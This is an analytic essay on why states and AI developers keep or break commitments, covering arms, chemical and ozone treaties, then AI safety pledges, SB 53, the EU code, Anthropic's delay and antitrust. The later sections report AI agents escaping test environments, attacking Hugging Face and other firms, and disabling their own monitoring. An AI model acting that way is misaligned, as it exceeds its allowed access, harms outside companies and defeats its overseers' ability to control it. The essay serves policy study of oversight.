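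### Two explanations of compliance

States seem to keep most of their agreements. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) think this is roughly what we should expect, for three reasons. Governments negotiate for years, so the final text usually suits those who sign it. Officials follow established rules by habit, because reconsidering whether each rule still serves their interests would take too much time. Governments also feel some obligation to keep their word. Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can prove that states generally comply. It is unclear, for example, how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey and Jordan against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

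In their view, governments seldom set out to break a treaty. Most breaches come from unclear wording, a lack of capacity, or the time it takes to change an economy. A government that promises to cut sulphur emissions by 30 percent has to write regulations and then get power stations and drivers to follow them. The remedies are clearer rules, ways to settle disputes, money and technical help. Punishment is expensive, hard to organise and rarely used.

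One of Chayes and Chayes's examples of unclear wording also shows a danger in being patient. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 required the United States and the Soviet Union to place new early-warning radars "on the periphery of the national territory". The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres from its border, and the United States did not react. The Soviet Union then built another at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, which Chayes and Chayes accept was a plain violation. Some observers thought that the United States had encouraged this violation by not reacting to the earlier radars.

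Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, argue that states comply because they sign treaties that require little of them. They compare states to a school orchestra that makes few mistakes despite losing most of its rehearsals, because it has switched to easier music. They judge a treaty by its depth, which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. By this measure, many arms agreements were shallow. For example, the second Strategic Arms Limitation treaty let the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads grow by 40 percent.

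The more a treaty requires of its members, the more each can gain by cheating, and the heavier the punishment needed to deter it. The same deterrence condition applies to companies, with a fine in place of retaliation. In the model that Downs and colleagues use, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent, and each would prefer to keep its own while the other cuts. A threat to retaliate for two periods is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even a threat to retaliate forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. These figures depend on invented payoffs, but they illustrate why some useful agreements may be impossible to sustain, whatever retaliation the members threaten.

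### Evidence that would separate them

A high rate of compliance fits both explanations, so it cannot settle the dispute. If Downs and colleagues are right, states should change their behaviour before they sign or not at all, treaties that require states to change a lot but lack enforcement should be rare or fail, and breaches should often be deliberate. If Chayes and Chayes are right, states should change their behaviour after they join, and help or clearer rules should end most breaches.

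von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, tested the timing on a promise that members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) can make not to restrict payments for foreign trade. Her data cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had signed restricted payments in 26 percent of the yearly observations, compared with 76 percent for those that had not. But much of the change came before signature. About four years before signing, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent. She concluded that the promise mostly picked out countries that were already willing to keep it.

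Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, answered that a treaty can both select willing states and constrain them. When they compared signatories with similar countries that had not signed, they again found a substantial effect. The timing is also weaker evidence against this constraint than it looks, because the IMF urged countries to lift their restrictions before signing, and some of the early change may have been preparation for the treaty. In any case, a government gains far less from restricting payments than from secretly acquiring a nuclear weapon.

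The motives behind breaches are easier to identify in arms control. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited the size of warships, Japan and Italy each built a cruiser about 20 percent heavier than announced. Ambiguity in the treaty cannot explain this, and neither can a lack of capacity, since both countries could have built a smaller ship.

The treaties on oil pollution from tankers show how hard it is to separate the effects of help and punishment on compliance. From 1954 to 1978 governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, with little success. They then required tankers to carry ballast water in separate tanks, to keep it from mixing with oil. Inspectors could check the tanks in port, and ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate. Detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, even though the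 tanks were expensive and took up cargo space. Supporters of Chayes and Chayes credit the easier checking, while Downs and colleagues emphasise the threat of detention. The new rules introduced both at once, so the case cannot show how well either would have worked alone.

### The plans of 1946

In January 1946 the American government asked a committee how the world could control atomic energy. Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, led the committee, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was its main technical adviser. The committee first considered a treaty banning atomic bombs, with inspectors to check that countries obeyed.

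The Acheson-Lilienthal committee unanimously rejected inspection as the only safeguard, for reasons reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. Peaceful and military uses of atomic energy need many of the same mines and plants, so inspectors would have to judge what a country intended to do with its material. A single plant of one type would need 300 inspectors, who would have to question individuals as well as check instruments. Inspectors also cannot look for a device that works on a principle unknown to them. Few good scientists would want to make a career of what the committee called an "immense and dreary task".

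The committee proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would do the dangerous work itself. It would control uranium mining, run the plants that could make material for bombs, and license safer activities to countries. The authority's interesting research would attract better staff. Inspection would be simpler because any country running a plant that could make bomb material would be in violation, whatever the plant's stated purpose.

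President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June. Baruch kept most of it but added penalties. OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history, reports that he wanted "immediate and certain" punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would start destroying its bombs only after the system was in place.

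The Soviet Union had several reasons to refuse. It would have had to admit foreign inspectors and give up its veto in a body it thought favoured the United States, which would meanwhile keep its bombs. Stalin was also building his own bomb and would not accept limits on Soviet sovereignty, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries ban and destroy atomic weapons first and set up controls afterwards. The Americans feared that the Soviet Union would use the interval to build bombs in secret. Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. A UN commission approved the American plan on 31 December 1946, but the Soviet Union opposed it in the Security Council.

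Neither explanation of compliance fits this failure well. Clearer wording or technical help would not have won Soviet consent. A powerful state may also refuse to sign a treaty strict enough to restrain it. Baruch's penalties were the sort of enforcement that Downs and colleagues think a deep agreement needs, but they gave the Soviet Union another reason to stay out.

Dropping the penalties would probably not have saved Baruch's plan. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They add that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. The proposed control over mines would also have weakened with time, because uranium turned out to be more abundant than people thought in 1946. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, describes the International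 Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, as a weaker version of the proposed authority. The agency mainly oversees what countries do, whereas the authority would have owned the dangerous plants. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers studying proposed international bodies for AI tend to treat Baruch's plan as a warning.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids members to develop, make or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

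The convention was shallow for the United States, which had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, but it would have required deep changes from the Soviet Union, which ignored it. At about the time it joined, the Soviet Union created Biopreparat, an organisation that did weapons research under cover of civilian work. The whole Soviet programme came to employ tens of thousands of people, who prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and other countries had no right to inspect the site. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

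None of the innocent causes that Chayes and Chayes list explains this violation, because the rule was clear and any government can refrain from weaponising smallpox. Fear may partly explain it, since some Soviet officials believed the Americans had kept a secret programme too. Inspections might therefore have reassured the Soviet Union about the Americans as well as exposing its own programme.

It is less certain that inspectors would have found the weapons. The same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon, and a laboratory can destroy a small stock before inspectors arrive and grow it again later. Members negotiated over an inspection system from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that inspections would miss cheats and expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. Agreement is no easier now. *Biosecurity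 in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that the convention already provides a legal basis for requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, but predicts that members will struggle to agree even on that.

Most countries appear to have kept the ban on biological weapons. They also had little reason to break it, because germs act slowly, are hard to aim and may infect the army that uses them.

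### Iraq's undeclared plants

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. Before 1991, the agency's inspectors in practice checked only what a government had declared. Iraq declared its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and inspectors regularly found the declared material in order.

Iraq passed its official inspections while it was developing ways to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings on the same site. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered a secret programme with thousands of staff. One of its methods, which separates uranium with large magnets, dated from the American bomb project of the 1940s, and many Western experts had dismissed it as obsolete.

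In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, which requires countries to report more of their nuclear activities. It also lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice and take samples, which may contain traces of uranium or plutonium that a government didn't report. More than 140 countries have brought it into force, but joining is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

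Better detection does not always change what a state does. Downs and colleagues recall an old arms control question about this problem, "After Detection—What?" In 1992 the IAEA found from samples that North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it admitted. Other governments responded with pressure and then with offers of fuel and reactors, but North Korea still built a bomb.

The overall effect of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty is hard to measure because countries that do not want nuclear weapons join most readily. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* reports that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. North Korea, however, made its first plutonium as a member. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* counts 13 statistical studies of the treaty's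 effect, with varying results.

### Destroying chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires members to declare their chemical weapons and destroy them while international inspectors watch. The inspectors also visit chemical factories. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes, and in July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of it.

Destroying the chemical weapons safely was expensive, and both the United States and Russia missed the final deadline of 2012. Russia lacked money and accepted foreign help, as Chayes and Chayes would recommend. The United States had the money, but people living near depots in Kentucky and Colorado objected to burning the weapons, and Congress made the army develop other methods. Neither delay was an attempt to keep the weapons. The cost overstates how much the treaty changed what the United States did, because in 1985, before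 the treaty existed, Congress had ordered the army to destroy most of its ageing stock.

Syria, by contrast, joined the convention and gave up its declared chemicals under threat of force, after years of persuasion had failed. In August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, and within weeks Syria agreed to join. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country in June 2014.

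But Syria had not given up everything. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and international investigators held the Syrian government responsible. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension of their mandate. The convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, a mild penalty for a government fighting to survive. Like the inspectors in Iraq before 1991, those in Syria could account for declared weapons much more easily than they could find hidden ones. They got willing help only after the government fell in December 2024.

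### The ozone layer and CFC-11

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required members to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments turned this into a ban, from 1996 for rich countries and from 2010 for developing ones. Governments report their own production. The protocol restricts trade with countries that have not joined, and a fund pays developing countries' extra costs of complying.

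Members of the Montreal Protocol have phased out 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to *Lessons for COP30*. Downs and colleagues still count the protocol as a shallow agreement, because most of the early cuts came before it was ratified and companies were already willing to make them. Their argument is fair for the early years but weaker for the later ban in developing countries, where the protocol's fund paid factories to change their equipment.

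In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that annual emissions of one of these gases, CFC-11, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes since 2012. Governments were reporting almost no production, so someone was probably making it illegally. A year later another team used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China. Campaigners had already found Chinese foam makers who said they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The Chinese government inspected factories and prosecuted some offenders. Annual global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, roughly to their level before the rise. Scientists never located the source of all the extra gas.

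This episode fits Chayes and Chayes's account quite well. The known offenders were companies, the government had trouble controlling them, and publicity was apparently enough to make it try harder. No other country had to punish China. But China as a whole gave up very little by stopping, because the gas only made foam slightly cheaper. Verification was also unusually easy, because the gas mixes into air that anyone can sample. Even so, the breach lasted about five years before scientists reported it.

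### Comparing the cases

| Agreement | Cost of compliance | Ease of verification | Gain from cheating | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch plan | Very high: foreign control of dangerous plants, and no Soviet bomb | Hard by inspection alone; easier if an authority owned the plants | Very high | The Soviet Union refused |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Low for most states, high for the Soviet Union | Very hard, and nobody had the job | Low for most states; the Soviet Union thought it high | Most states seem to have complied; the Soviet Union cheated on a vast scale |
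| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Low for states that did not want a bomb, high for Iraq | Fairly easy at declared sites, hard elsewhere | Very high for a few states | Most complied; Iraq cheated, and North Korea cheated and left |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | High in money, moderate in military terms | Easy for declared stocks, hard for hidden ones | Low for most states, high for Syria's government | Members destroyed all declared stocks; Syria kept using the weapons |
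| Montreal Protocol | Moderate, and lower once substitutes were cheap | Easy overall, harder to trace to a factory | Small, and mostly for companies | Near-complete phase-out; illegal CFC-11 rose, then fell |

Five agreements cannot show how much each of these factors matters. In the Montreal Protocol, compliance was affordable, cheating was visible and the gain from it was small, so any of the three could explain the success. The cases are also famous, several of them because somebody cheated, and violations that were never discovered are missing altogether. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the events of 1946 as a single observation whose outcome one large shock might have changed, and advise learning more from how the decisions were made than from the result.

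The cases do count against relying on goodwill and help alone. The Soviet, Iraqi and Syrian breaches were deliberate, and they mattered most. Chayes and Chayes may well be right that most breaches are innocent, because most treaties require little and most governments have no reason to cheat. But safety depends on the member least willing to comply, as it does with a handful of giant companies.

Enforcement also has limits. The threat of air strikes worked on Syria in 2013 because Syria was weak, and even then it worked only partly. Nobody could have threatened the Soviet Union in the same way, and it could have vetoed any investigation. None of the five agreements made a powerful state keep a burdensome promise that others could not check.

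## Whether AI developers do what is asked of them

AI developers have made many promises about safety since 2023, and laws in Europe and California now make some of those promises legal duties. Several of the companies that made promises are also subject to these laws, which allows a rough comparison between what they do voluntarily and what they do when the law requires it. As with weapons treaties, much depends on whether outsiders can check what the companies do.

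### Promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven American companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple the following year. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined what all 16 had done by the end of 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave each company a point for every indicator that its own public documents showed it had met. Two researchers scored each company separately. They agreed about three quarters of the time, and the whole team resolved the disagreements.

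The 16 companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple scored lowest with 13. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, as the American testing centre was then called.

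Companies scored lowest on the commitment to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average score on this commitment was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure, so a company that protects its model weights well but doesn't say so gets no credit for it. It may have a good reason not to disclose its defences, since the details would help a thief. Some scores are also too generous. Companies averaged 92 percent on labelling AI-made audio and images, partly because those that make neither usually got full marks.

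The study also cannot show that the commitments changed anything, because it has no comparison group of companies that made none. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, and the September group averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the commitments mostly attracted companies that were already willing to comply, much as the IMF's commitment on currency restrictions attracted willing countries.

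### Seoul and Paris

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit in February 2025. Each company had to describe which risks it would find intolerable and what it would do if a model came close to posing them. Four more companies joined later. By March 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, had counted twelve published frameworks, so at least eight of the twenty companies had missed the deadline.

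Twelve out of twenty is a fairly good result for a promise with no penalty for breaking it. The request was specific and had a date, and anyone could see whether the document existed. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. This promise is far more demanding, and it is far harder to check because each company sets its own thresholds, measures the risk itself and can revise the framework later.

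The newest set of promises is the Paris Call, which President Macron of France announced on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published that day, lists six states and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. A day later, the list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also included Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but no longer included the Japanese company Sakana AI. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary took part in the discussions.

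Developers that signed the Paris Call promised to have mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. They also promised to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. A company that already lets American or British government testers examine its models may therefore have to do nothing more to keep this promise. The declaration sets no common limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that it lacks teeth.

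Whether or not a company signs a commitment is a poor guide to its conduct. Google did not sign the Paris Call but had the third-highest score on the White House commitments. Its absence from the Call matters more for the future, because Google cannot be embarrassed for breaking a promise it did not make.

### Europe's code and the first questions

Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties apply to every developer that offers a model in Europe. Following the code is one way for a company to show that it meets those duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed in the summer of 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

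Meta's refusal to sign the code was legal, because a company can meet its duties another way. But Meta has to persuade the regulator that its own method is good enough, whereas a signatory can point to the code. This gave companies a self-interested reason to sign, which the White House commitments had not offered, and may help explain why most leading Western developers signed.

Mätzler, whose firm represents developers before the AI Office, describes the office's approach before August 2026 as very cooperative. On 24 August, the office sent its first formal requests for information, which showed that it now expected companies to have their documents ready, to have appointed a representative in the EU, and to have either signed the code or covered the code's three chapters some other way. It sent extra questions to developers of the models that pose the greatest risks.

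The European Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to a report by Rapporteur that Uuk summarises. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

The companies' answers are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how fully they have complied. Even if the answers are complete, the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations, a problem that three campaign groups raised in an open letter to EU leaders. The groups want the EU to be able to verify, for example, how much computing power a company used and what its tests found. Gujarat's plants likewise submitted the required audits, but the audits concealed their pollution.

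### Keeping one's own rules in California

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that the law lets companies design their own safety practices because they hold most of the technical knowledge, while government bodies check their claims.

OpenAI published its framework under California's AI safety law in May. In it, OpenAI said it would place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the company then released a preview and a full version of GPT-5.6, and later GPT-6 Astra, without publishing a tier for any of them. The Midas Project, a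 watchdog group, alleges at least three violations of the law.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under an older internal policy, its Preparedness Framework, and published the results, which included the highest rating for cyberattack danger for Astra. But the Midas Project points out that the older policy has no assessment for loss of control. No court has ruled on the dispute.

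If the Midas Project is right, the law got OpenAI to make a broader promise than it had made on its own, but not to keep it. The dispute also shows that letting companies write their own rules gives them a reason to promise less, since OpenAI could have avoided the allegation by doing so.

The duty to report incidents has a different weakness. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said that the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. The law generally requires a company to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. A developer could therefore comply fully while the state learns about such an attack from the news.

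### The lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. The suit relies on older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances instead of SB 53. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its models had escaped while telling the public that it tested them under strict control. It also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by sending mostly public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

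OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, but only OpenAI knows. California says it still has no detailed account of them.

OpenAI says that California's lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. Its spokesperson told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the company has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the hack. The attorney general's case partly supports this account, since it cites OpenAI's published admission that agents inside the company had disabled their monitoring. If such disclosures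 become evidence in lawsuits, developers may make fewer of them.

The fines are small for a company of OpenAI's size. SB 53 allows up to $1 million for each violation, so the three that the Midas Project alleges could cost OpenAI up to $3 million, or about two hours of its 2025 revenue of roughly $13 billion. The older law allows $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both OpenAI entities named in the suit, the total would be $400,000, though it could be far higher if the court counted every customer the company misled. The suit also asks the court to confiscate related profits and to order changes in how OpenAI operates, which would matter much more.

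### Export controls on chips

American export controls are the oldest binding rules in this field. Since 2022 they have restricted the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China, although the government has changed the limits several times. The controls apply mainly to chip makers and dealers.

The large manufacturers seem to have followed the letter of the export rules. Nvidia, the leading maker, designed and sold weaker chips that fell just inside the limits. Smugglers have moved restricted chips through third countries, and American prosecutors have brought several cases. The number of chips smuggled is uncertain because only the shipments that were caught are known. The pattern resembles the case of illegal CFC-11 in China, where the main offenders were small, hard to find and attracted by a price difference. A well-known manufacturer with government customers has far more to lose by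 breaking the rules.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Slowing down is among the hardest things AI developers are asked to do. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to improve its models more slowly, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). On 30 November he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend.

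No law required Anthropic to pause pretraining for six weeks, and Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the pause. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a fair description of the disadvantage to Anthropic.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 6 percent of the six weeks. This is presumably partly because smaller experiments continue at Anthropic and its competitors have not slowed down. The group's response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), calls the essay a step in the right direction but argues that making AI safe will take many years of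 slowdown, which only an international agreement could provide. The estimate does not account for what Anthropic does with the six weeks. If it uses them to make one model's weights much harder to steal, the delay may have been worthwhile even though it hardly postpones dangerous capabilities.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable AI. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put this wait into the AI Futures Project's model and found that it would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. In the same model, the 60-day wait that Amodei proposes for the industry would cause a delay of 126 days, while he had hoped for an extra year or two. The effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model,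 which is only slightly worse.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic's offer to driving towards a cliff in thick fog and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. If six more generations of models bring AI to the critical point, as he supposes, the waits add up to 84 days.

There is also no independent check on the delay. An outsider cannot easily tell whether a company has chosen to hold back a training run or is waiting for its chips. Amodei's account may be accurate, but other developers have to take his word for it, and so would a government that wanted them all to delay training runs too.

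### Restraint that needs company

The gap between six weeks and three days shows why a developer might refuse to slow down alone even if it wanted everyone to slow down. It would bear nearly all of the burden, and the world would benefit little. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together.

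Employees of the companies concerned have an interest in blaming competition. Competition makes restraint harder but not impossible, since any one company could still slow down, as Anthropic did. But the employees are right that a company acting alone cannot slow the industry. A developer willing to slow down therefore needs assurance that its competitors will do the same more than it needs the threat of a fine.

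Competition law, called antitrust in the United States, may also hinder joint restraint by AI developers, because it forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to such an agreement (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

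Public statements in favour of a slowdown are weak evidence that AI companies have agreed to one, particularly when they keep releasing models. An actual agreement to pause would carry a greater risk under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a rule that stopped engineers from bidding against each other on price, and rejected their argument that the rule protected public safety. A court could treat a pause among AI companies the same way, even if the companies were sincere about safety.

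Amodei has asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that safety work can go ahead without one. Both positions are reasonable, because sharing test results is much less risky under competition law than agreeing on release dates. Most experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law requiring every developer to wait would avoid most of the problem, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with each other.

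### Models that broke out of tests

A developer may also be willing to comply with a limit but find that its models do not. According to the attorney general, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days in July. OpenAI says it did not learn that it had lost control until Hugging Face told it days later.

Other developers had similar incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. It concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta confirmed an incident of its own, and The Indian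 Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reports that Google did too.

None of these companies stood to gain from a break-in at another firm, so deterrence in the usual sense would have achieved little. They lacked reliable control over what their models did, so the incidents are evidence for OpenAI's point that the whole industry has this problem.

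California's complaint makes a good case that this account is incomplete. The attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. A company that cannot keep a model within limits can still decide whether to run it, what to connect it to and how many people monitor it, and a penalty can change those decisions. If it turns out that nobody can test some models safely, a developer can still comply by not testing them, though it then learns less about what they might do after release.

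### Which requests developers have met

| Request | Cost to the company | Can outsiders see the result? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe what a model can do | Low, and good for sales | Yes | All 16 companies in the White House study did |
| Publish a safety framework | Low | Yes | 12 published by March 2025, out of 20 that had promised |
| Sign the EU code | Low to moderate | Yes | Most leading Western developers signed; Meta refused |
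| Protect model weights | High | Hardly | 11 of 16 companies disclosed nothing that earned a point |
| Rate each model under one's own framework | Moderate | Yes | OpenAI allegedly failed to for three releases, which it disputes |
| Disclose losses of control | High for a company's reputation | Rarely, without legal powers | OpenAI published 27 and told investigators of more than 80 |
| Delay a more capable model | Very high | Hardly | Anthropic reports a delay of at least six weeks |

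Companies have generally signed and published what governments asked them to, mostly because doing so demanded little of them. They have done least where a request was burdensome and hard to check. Anthropic's delay is the main exception, though a small one. OpenAI's missing risk tiers are an exception in the other direction, because publishing them should have done the company little harm beyond the embarrassment of a high score.

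Publicity has had some effect. Hugging Face was able to disclose the July attack, and OpenAI then published far more about its failures than it had before. But publicity depends on someone outside the company finding out, and in most of the 80 incidents no victim came forward.

Neither SB 53 nor the EU's rules for general-purpose models has led to a known fine, so penalties are largely untested. Legal powers have been more useful for obtaining information. The count of more than 80 incidents came from an investigation that began in September and included a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence, though Bonta says the company still resisted. The Commission has now asked OpenAI and Anthropic similar questions. It can fine a large developer hundreds of millions of euros for breaking the rules, which California cannot do under SB 53.

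## How the three conditions strengthen and weaken one another

California learned of OpenAI's 80 incidents because its legislators had given the attorney general power to demand evidence. Public acceptance had increased the state's governing capacity, and fear of further demands may now make OpenAI more willing to comply. The conditions can also conflict, since the public may refuse to accept the monitoring that makes a regulator effective.

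### Consent that depends on other people

In *Consent, Dissent, and Patriotism*, the political scientist Margaret Levi (1998) examines why young men in six countries volunteered for the wars of the twentieth century or refused to. She argues that people consent to a demanding request if they believe that both the government and their fellow citizens are behaving fairly, which she calls contingent consent. In Canada, for example, English speakers volunteered in large numbers, while French speakers resisted because they thought the federal government had broken its promises on bilingual education and feared that officers would give orders only in English.

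The law requires people to pay taxes and follow safety rules. Levi (2019), in *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, describes three ways people respond to such requirements. Those who consider the government neither trustworthy nor legitimate obey only if it forces them. Those who consider it trustworthy, meaning that it keeps its promises, acts fairly and delivers services, obey if they believe the government will make others obey too. Those who also consider it legitimate obey without force or that assurance.

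People in the middle group will comply without being threatened themselves, but only if they see the government catch cheats. Governing capacity therefore supports willingness to comply even among honest people. Levi's evidence is about citizens, but companies have a more obvious reason to care whether others comply, because a competitor that skips a costly safeguard can charge less.

A dispute in Nairobi shows the same reasoning. As rubbish piled up and roads decayed, residents of the wealthy suburb of Karen-Langata sued the city council, which had not shown them how it spent their taxes. The High Court made the council set up a joint fund with the suburb and collect the suburb's local taxes only through that fund.

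### Whether competence builds acceptance

In *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs*, Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009) looked for links between competence and acceptance in a 2005 survey of 23,151 people in 18 African countries. Respondents said whether they agreed that the tax department, the courts and the police always had the right to make people obey. Those who thought officials were honest and would enforce the law were about 17 percentage points more likely to agree than those who thought the opposite. The difference was about 8 points for believing the government treated people fairly, and 2 points for never having gone without food in the past year.

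Food was the survey's only measure of what the government delivered. Harvests and family income also affect food, so the 2 points are weak evidence that services matter little. The measure of competence included whether the state would pursue a top official who evaded tax, so the 17 points fit contingent consent, in which people want to know that the powerful are paying tax too.

The survey cannot show which came first, because people who already accept the government may think better of its officials. Nobody checked whether the respondents actually paid their taxes.

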